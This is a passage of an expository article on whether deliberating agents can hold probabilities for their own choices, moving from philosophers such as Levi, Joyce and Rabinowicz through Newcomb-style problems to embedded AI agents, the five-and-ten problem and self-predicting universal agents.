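This is a good answer to Hájek's appeal to formal principles, since those principles ignore the time that reasoning takes. But it doesn't explain why Anna should have a gap. Marple has new evidence that makes her old figure out of date, whereas Anna has no new evidence about her habits. Marple also has some opinion while she is in the garden. If she had to decide at three o'clock whether to leave the butler alone with a witness, she would act on a provisional estimate. Liu and Price allow that she may keep the 75% in mind, marked as under review, and they regard it as a matter of terminology whether to call this a credence.

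They also consider whether people are unable to predict and choose at the same time. They imagine two machines that move left or right at random. The first tosses an internal coin and can calculate, while the coin is in the air, that each direction has a probability of one half. The second has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that instead, and it can't calculate anything until the processor is plugged back in. If people were like the second machine, the strong thesis would be true of them, but only because of how they happen to be built.

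### Answering by deciding

Liu and Price think there is a deeper reason, which they take from Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window. If they asked what she believed yesterday, she would examine her own mind instead. Philosophers call this feature of thinking about one's own present beliefs *transparency*, because the person looks through the question about her belief to a question about the world.

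Moran extends the idea to action. If someone asks Anna at eight o'clock what she is going to do, she considers the reasons for walking and for taking the bus, and answers by deciding. She then knows what she will do because she has made up her mind, not because she has studied evidence about herself. Liu and Price argue that she can't also answer the question from evidence while she is making up her mind, and this is the version of the strong thesis they accept.

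Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. Every morning the landlady asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. She wants an order for today and a forecast for tomorrow. After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. They think the second question now only repeats the first. An assistant on the guest's phone could make the forecast, but it isn't responsible for the order, so on Moran's conception of agency it isn't part of the agent.

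### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. He accepts that they have option probabilities but thinks these differ from other credences because they are *self-fulfilling*, an idea he takes from David Velleman.

Suppose Anna is sure that she will do whatever she decides to do:

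P(walk | decides to walk) = 1 and P(walk | decides to take the bus) = 0

If she thinks it 60% likely that she will decide to walk, she must also think it 60% likely that she will walk. As she comes to see walking as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. With most subjects this would be wishful thinking, but here her growing confidence helps bring about the decision, so it counts as evidence that she will walk. So, Joyce says, she doesn't have to match her credence to her record of past mornings. He calls this claim the *evidential autonomy thesis* and limits it to the choice she is making now.

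Joyce agrees with Spohn that option probabilities have no place in evaluating the options. In a passage that Liu and Price quote from his 2002 article, he says it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." He wants option probabilities in order to explain how an agent's deliberation causes her to act.

Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in words. Joyce and Levi both think Anna gradually forms an intention to walk. Joyce treats the intention as partly a belief that she will walk, so in his view she has a credence that she will walk the whole time she is forming it. Liu and Price ascribe a different usage to Ramsey and Levi, in which an intention is not a belief and Anna believes she will walk only once she has formed the intention. When Levi says she can't predict her choice, he means she can't predict it from evidence, and Joyce agrees that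 she may set such evidence aside.

They are right about much of the dispute, but part of it is substantive. Joyce says that Anna *may* ignore her record. Liu and Price, following Moran, call this a little too weak and think that she has to ignore it. Rabinowicz could accept Joyce's version, since a person who may ignore an estimate may also keep it. Liu and Price also show that Joyce's explanation is incomplete. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, yet people can have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. So the fact that a belief will make itself true doesn't explain why one may ignore earlier evidence about it, and Liu and Price think that transparency does.

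They partly accept Rabinowicz's view. One can record the credence Anna had before deliberating and still call it a credence, but they think it no longer functions as credences normally do. Hájek reports that Price similarly suggested in a 2015 talk that option probabilities may exist during deliberation but are "muted". Hájek regards this as a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence. Price's suggestion is also close to the reading that Rabinowicz offered defenders of the strong thesis, on which Anna has the estimate but doesn't use it in choosing.

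### A poor record of keeping resolutions

Most of these examples involve easy choices. In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova argues that the real difficulty lies with actions that are hard to carry out. In her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, a woman thinking of running a marathon has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Vavova compares her with a runner who always keeps such resolutions but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both.

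Vavova thinks the women themselves should treat the two figures differently. Nobody can decide to win a lottery, but keeping up the training is up to the runner. If she treats her record like lottery odds, she is mistaken about what she controls, and she may give up as a result. Ignoring the record would also be a mistake. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange for support and avoid trying in a stressful month. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without crowding it out.

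She sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more than 30% confident of success even though she accepts that the objective chance is 30%. This would violate the *Principal Principle*, which says that a person's credence should match the chance when she knows it. Or the runner might keep the estimate of 30% but regard it as less well supported than the lottery odds. The second seems better, since the runner would still have a reason to plan for failure and could quickly become more confident if the training went well.

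However, her record mostly concerns choices she will make later, such as whether to get up and run on a cold morning in March, and Levi allows her to predict those. Howard Sobel had similarly told Rabinowicz that people deliberate mainly about the future and need to know how likely they are to carry out their plans. Rabinowicz replied that defenders of the strong thesis can agree. Vavova's example shows that self-prediction is useful in planning, but not that the runner needs to assign a probability to making the resolution today.

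### Predicting and deciding at the same time

Some philosophers suspect that predicting one's own behaviour is a way of avoiding responsibility for it. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, describes a friend who comes into money and announces that he will gamble it away. He agrees there are better uses for it but says he is only predicting what he will do. White thinks the friend shows a kind of bad faith, because he treats his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

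But a person can also use such a prediction responsibly. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. If Pierre expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, he may be justified in telling it now, in company where it will do little harm. He would not be justified in telling it to make himself popular, on the grounds that he was going to tell it anyway.

In the same paper, Hieronymi adds to her adoption case a second example of someone who predicts a decision and still makes it. She imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. It would be strange to insist that she must have lost confidence in the scientists when she decided. She admits that if she predicted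 her choice from the reasons she would use to make it, she might end up making the choice while predicting it. Her examples avoid this because the predictions in them rest on what other people tell her.

Anna's estimate avoids it too, since it rests on how often she has walked and not on her reasons for walking today. This suggests that transparency answers only part of what Rabinowicz asked. He wanted to know why Anna should keep her estimate out of her choice if it does no harm. Liu and Price have a good answer to that. If she settled the question by consulting the estimate, she would be making a forecast when she needed to make a decision. But the strong thesis is that she has no estimate at all, and transparency doesn't show that a belief is missing, even when the belief is about the weather. When someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window, but she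 may already have believed it because she had heard the forecast.

Liu and Price could reply that they count something as a deliberating agent's credence only if she is answerable for it in Moran's sense. The strong thesis would then be true, but largely because of how they use the word "credence", whereas Rabinowicz uses it for any strength of belief. Their argument also doesn't weaken his point about saving effort. If Anna thinks it only 2% likely that she will cycle, she can use that figure to decide what to think about first and still choose between walking and the bus on their merits.

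## What changes for evidential and causal decision theory, and for agents that model themselves?

In Levi's view, the strong thesis is a problem for both leading theories of choice. In *evidential decision theory*, an act's value depends on the probabilities of its outcomes given that the agent does it, so an act ranks highly if learning that one had done it would be good news. In *causal decision theory*, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, with states outside the agent's influence weighted by their unconditional probabilities. The strong thesis seems to rule out the conditional probabilities that evidential theory needs and some of the unconditional ones that causal theory needs.

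### Conditional probabilities with gaps

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Anna's credence that she will be late if she walks would then be P(late and walk) / P(walk). Under the strong thesis she assigns no probability to walking, so the ratio is undefined.

Rabinowicz adopts a solution that Spohn suggested in 1978. Anna can judge that she is 50% likely to be late if she walks and 10% likely if she takes the bus, without calculating either figure from anything else. If being on time is worth 10 and being late 0, walking has an evidential value of 5 and the bus 9. Her other credences may have gaps, as long as someone could fill them in without contradicting the ratio formula. Anna meets this condition because, for any value x of P(walk), setting P(late) to 0.1 + 0.4x keeps her credences consistent with the formula.

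The gaps have to extend to some of her other conditional credences. Suppose Anna also thinks it 92% likely that she will have walked if she turns out to be late, and 56% likely if she turns out to be on time. Then

P(walk) = 0.92 × P(late) + 0.56 × [1 − P(late)]

P(late) = 0.5 × P(walk) + 0.1 × [1 − P(walk)]

These two equations have only one solution, in which P(walk) is about 0.7. Anna must therefore lack at least some credences in acts conditional on outcomes, although a colleague who sees her arrive late can have them. Evidential decision theory still works because it doesn't use these credences.

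Gaps in a person's probabilities for her own acts are a problem for the theory's original version, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey started from a person's preference ranking of propositions of every kind, including those about her own acts, and derived her probabilities and utilities from it. A complete ranking gives her probabilities for her options. To allow the gaps, one has to weaken Jeffrey's conditions on preference, and there is no natural way to exempt acts because his theory treats them like any other propositions. Jeffrey later accepted that a person may have probabilities for some propositions and none for others.

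Levi doesn't regard this as a drawback. He prefers the older approach of the statistician Leonard Savage, who distinguished acts, states and consequences. As Levi reads him, Savage assigned unconditional probabilities in a given problem only to propositions about states, not to those about acts or consequences. Levi thinks the strong thesis allows only theories that rely solely on the probabilities of consequences given each option. These theories give the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's. Rabinowicz and Levi thus agree on what the strong thesis would rule out. Levi thinks the thesis is important because many philosophers favour the theories it excludes.

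### Newcomb's problem

The best-known conflict between the evidential and causal theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever she chooses.

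Let A be the proposition that she takes one box and E the proposition that the predictor expected this. Her credence in E is an average of her credences in E given each choice, weighted by how likely she is to make it:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + [1 − P(A)] × P(E | not-A)

Solving for P(A) gives the formula already used for Anna's probability of walking:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

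Causal theory weights the predictor's possible predictions by their unconditional probabilities. If the agent's credence in E is 0.34, her probability of taking one box is

(0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3

The strong thesis forbids this, so she can't have the credence of 0.34 either.

Levi adds a difficulty for evidential theory. He takes the predictor's accuracy to mean that the agent is very likely to take one box if the predictor expected her to. Evidential theory instead uses the probability of the prediction given her choice. To calculate that, she needs P(E), the probability that the predictor expected her to take one box. If 90% of each kind of prediction come true and P(E) is 0.34, she is about 82% likely to find the million if she takes one box. But these figures also imply a probability of about 0.37 that she will take one box. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper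 decision problem, and so not a case in which causal theory conflicts with its rivals.

Joyce replied in his 2002 article that causal decision theory doesn't require an agent to predict her own acts, and that she may do so without harm because such beliefs are self-fulfilling. Newcomb's problem supports his first point. At a credence of 0.34 in E, the causal expected value is $340,000 for taking one box and $341,000 for taking both. The difference is $1,000 at every credence, so the agent can rank the options without having a credence in E. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, a later talk by Joyce (2009), also treats option probabilities as irrelevant to this problem.

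Evidential theory can do without P(E) too, if the problem states how accurate the predictor is for each choice. One box is then worth $900,000 and both boxes $101,000. So the two theories still disagree about what to do, even if the strong thesis is true. Levi asks how a causal theorist who accepts the thesis could ever depart from Savage. They can because Levi applies Savage's method only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require only that the acts don't influence the states. Levi denies that either kind of independence can hold without the other. His rejection of Newcomb's problem seems to depend more on that denial than on the strong thesis.

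### Death in Damascus

Option probabilities matter more in Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. A traveller can flee to town a or stay in town b. Death is waiting in the town where he predicted she would be, and his predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever town she chooses. Escaping is worth 1 and dying is worth 0.

If p is her probability of going to a, her credence that Death is in a is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Under causal decision theory, the value of going to a is the probability that Death is in b, which is 0.9 − 0.8p, and the value of staying in b is the probability that Death is in a, which is 0.1 + 0.8p.

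| Probability of going to a | Causal value of going to a | Causal value of staying in b | Evidential value of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.1 |

The causal ranking of the options reverses at p = 0.5, which is why the traveller keeps changing her mind. Evidential theory gives both options a value of 0.1 whatever p is, since either choice is 90% likely to lead to Death. Without a value for p, the causal value of each option could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and neither option is better at every value of p. A causal theorist who accepts the strong thesis therefore can't use the ranking method that worked in Newcomb's problem.

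Joyce's 2009 talk offers a solution that relies on option probabilities. In his example, which comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, someone is deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss, but it also gives 70% of those who have it the nerve to shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they never miss.

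At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so once she has decided to shoot, shooting is worth only −5. If she decides not to, her probability of having the lesion drops to 12.5%, and shooting would be worth 7.5. Egan argued that causal theory wrongly recommends shooting. Joyce replies that the theory gives the value of her options at each moment, and that she shouldn't act on those values until she has taken account of the evidence from her own inclinations. She should keep deliberating until her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. Both options are then worth 0, and she may choose either.

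Her probability of shooting at that point depends on what she holds fixed. If she still thinks that 75% of those who shoot and 12.5% of those who don't have the lesion, her probability of shooting is 0.6. If she still thinks that 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it shoot, it is 0.4. Joyce prefers 0.4 but admits he has no principled argument for it. He also says these final probabilities are no longer simply predictions, because they measure how strongly she is drawn to each act. Rabinowicz's defence of option probabilities as strengths of belief therefore fits the earlier stages of Joyce's model better than its end.

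Rabinowicz mentions that Ellery Eells used similar updating to defend evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Eells argued that as the agent learns about her own inclinations, taking one box gives her less and less new information about the prediction, so the evidential value of taking one box approaches its causal value.

### Absentminded drivers and copies

In another note, Rabinowicz points to a problem that limiting the strong thesis to present choices doesn't solve. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein imagined a driver whose route has two identical motorway exits and who can't remember at either one whether she has already passed the other. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

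At an exit, the driver needs to know how likely she is to drive on at the other one. She knows that she will have the same beliefs and preferences there and will decide in the same way, so her estimate also applies to what she is about to do. Suppose the estimate is 2/3. On a common analysis, her credence that she is at the first exit is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6, since she reaches the second only if she passes the first. Driving on is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the estimate gives her no reason to change her behaviour. With an estimate of 1/2, driving on would be worth 2 and leaving only 1.33.

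A defender of the strong thesis could tell the driver to choose a policy before she sets out, such as spinning a wheel at each exit. That doesn't help if she has made no plan and has to decide at an exit.

Two copies of a computer program are in much the same position as the driver at her two exits. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, discuss a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If a program is certain the copies will act alike and thinks the other is 40% likely to cooperate, it must think the same of itself. The strong thesis rules out that estimate of its own action, so it also rules out the estimate of the other copy's. The program can still compare its options, as in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theory recommends cooperating,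 because each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Causal theory recommends defecting, because a defector gets 1 more than it would by cooperating, whatever the other copy does.

### The five-and-ten problem

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world includes itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difficulties this causes with a program that can take $5 or $10 and values only money. If the program can work out from its own code that it will take $10, then taking $5 has probability 0, and the ratio formula gives the value of taking $5 as 0/0. The weak thesis rules out this probability of 0.

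A program that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking $5 yields some specific amount and taking $10 yields a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let S be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If there were a proof of S, the program would find it and take $5. S would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this conditional can also prove S. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

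Giving an agent some uncertainty about what it will do often doesn't make its conditional probabilities sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right has a positive probability, so the agent satisfies the weak thesis and the probabilities conditional on going right are defined. But the agent associates going right with being broken, so it goes left for a bad reason.

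A more promising remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, for example by having it switch to another act whenever it is too sure what it will do. This mechanically enforces something like the weak thesis, and the agent can learn from the results. But an unpredictable act may have different results from a settled habit. An applicant for a security guard job might get away with a theft that nobody could have predicted, but if she were disposed to steal and the interviewer could tell, she might never be hired.

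Demski and Garrabrant note that people have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know they will take it. People consider what would happen if they took the $5, without asking what would have to be wrong with them to do so. This fits Spohn's view that a person can choose without assigning probabilities to their options.

### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, examine a related error in *sequence models*, programs such as language models that learn to predict the next item in a series. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the data, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is there. When the model then chooses for itself, it gives each box a probability of one half and picks at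 random. If it picks box 1, it treats this choice as if the expert had made it and assigns probability one to winning, although its chance is still one half.

The remedy is to treat the model's own acts as *interventions*, which provide evidence about their effects but not about their causes. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, the best of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own acts as evidence raises its credence that a machine is best from 0.2 to 0.6 when it chooses that machine, before seeing whether it pays out. This is why such a model mostly played an inferior machine in two of three sample runs. With interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs, though three runs are only an illustration.

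Ortega and colleagues note that engineers who design control systems avoid the problem by leaving the controller out of the probabilistic model. This resembles Spohn's rule that decision models should contain no probabilities for acts. But the corrected model still assigns probabilities to its options and uses them to pick its acts. It goes wrong only if it treats its own choice as evidence, as if it had chosen with the expert's knowledge. In the dilemma between copies, by contrast, one program's choice is evidence of what the other will do, because both run the same code.

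### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment but doesn't include itself in any of them. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that also predicts its own behaviour. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, it gives more weight to policies that have predicted its acts well. It then chooses the act with the highest value, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people also plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Levi could accept this use of self-prediction, because it concerns later choices.

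Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, whereas the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe use hypotheses that each cover a whole universe, including the agent. An agent's own act can therefore be evidence about other agents that resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues base their account of how such agents settle into stable behaviour partly on later work by Spohn, who in 2003 defended equilibria in which the players' acts depend on one another.

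They also assume a *grain of uncertainty*, which means the agent must give every possible act a positive probability. Otherwise the probabilities conditional on some acts would be undefined. This closely matches Rabinowicz's weak thesis. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions of its own acts become more accurate but never certain. As in the cosmic-ray example, this doesn't guarantee good choices. An agent may believe that any departure from its habits would show that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never test the belief. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, can fail to learn the best policy.

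### Is a stored self-prediction a credence?

Levi holds that a credence is useful only if it helps determine expected values. At first sight, these agents' self-predictions don't seem to do this. The agent that plans without limit ignores its prediction of its present act and compares only what would follow from each act.

But the agent works out what would follow by using Bayes' rule:

P(universe | act) = P(universe) × P(act | universe) / P(act)

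The last term is an option probability. Suppose the agent and its copy run the same program, which cooperates either 90% or 10% of the time, and each chooses independently. If the agent thinks the two programs equally likely, its option probability of cooperating is 0.5. Given that it cooperates, it is 90% likely to be running the more cooperative program, so its copy is 82% likely to cooperate. Given that it defects, its copy is 18% likely to cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. If the agent were initially only 10% confident that it was running the more cooperative program, its option probability of cooperating would be 0.18, and cooperating would be worth 1.00 and defecting 1.22.

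In this example, the agent's beliefs about which program it is running affect which act is best and also fix its option probabilities, so it can't keep those beliefs and comply with the strong thesis. A differently built machine could store the conditional probabilities directly, as Rabinowicz suggested for evidential theory, and have no option probabilities.

By Levi's four-option argument, the agent's betting rate for cooperating would be 1 whenever cooperating was best, while its stored probability was 0.5. If credences are betting rates, the stored probability is therefore not a credence, even though the agent uses it to calculate expected values. Levi could reply that a machine that calculates which program it is running is observing itself, not deliberating. But the machine uses the result to choose its act, so Levi would need to say more about what deliberation involves.
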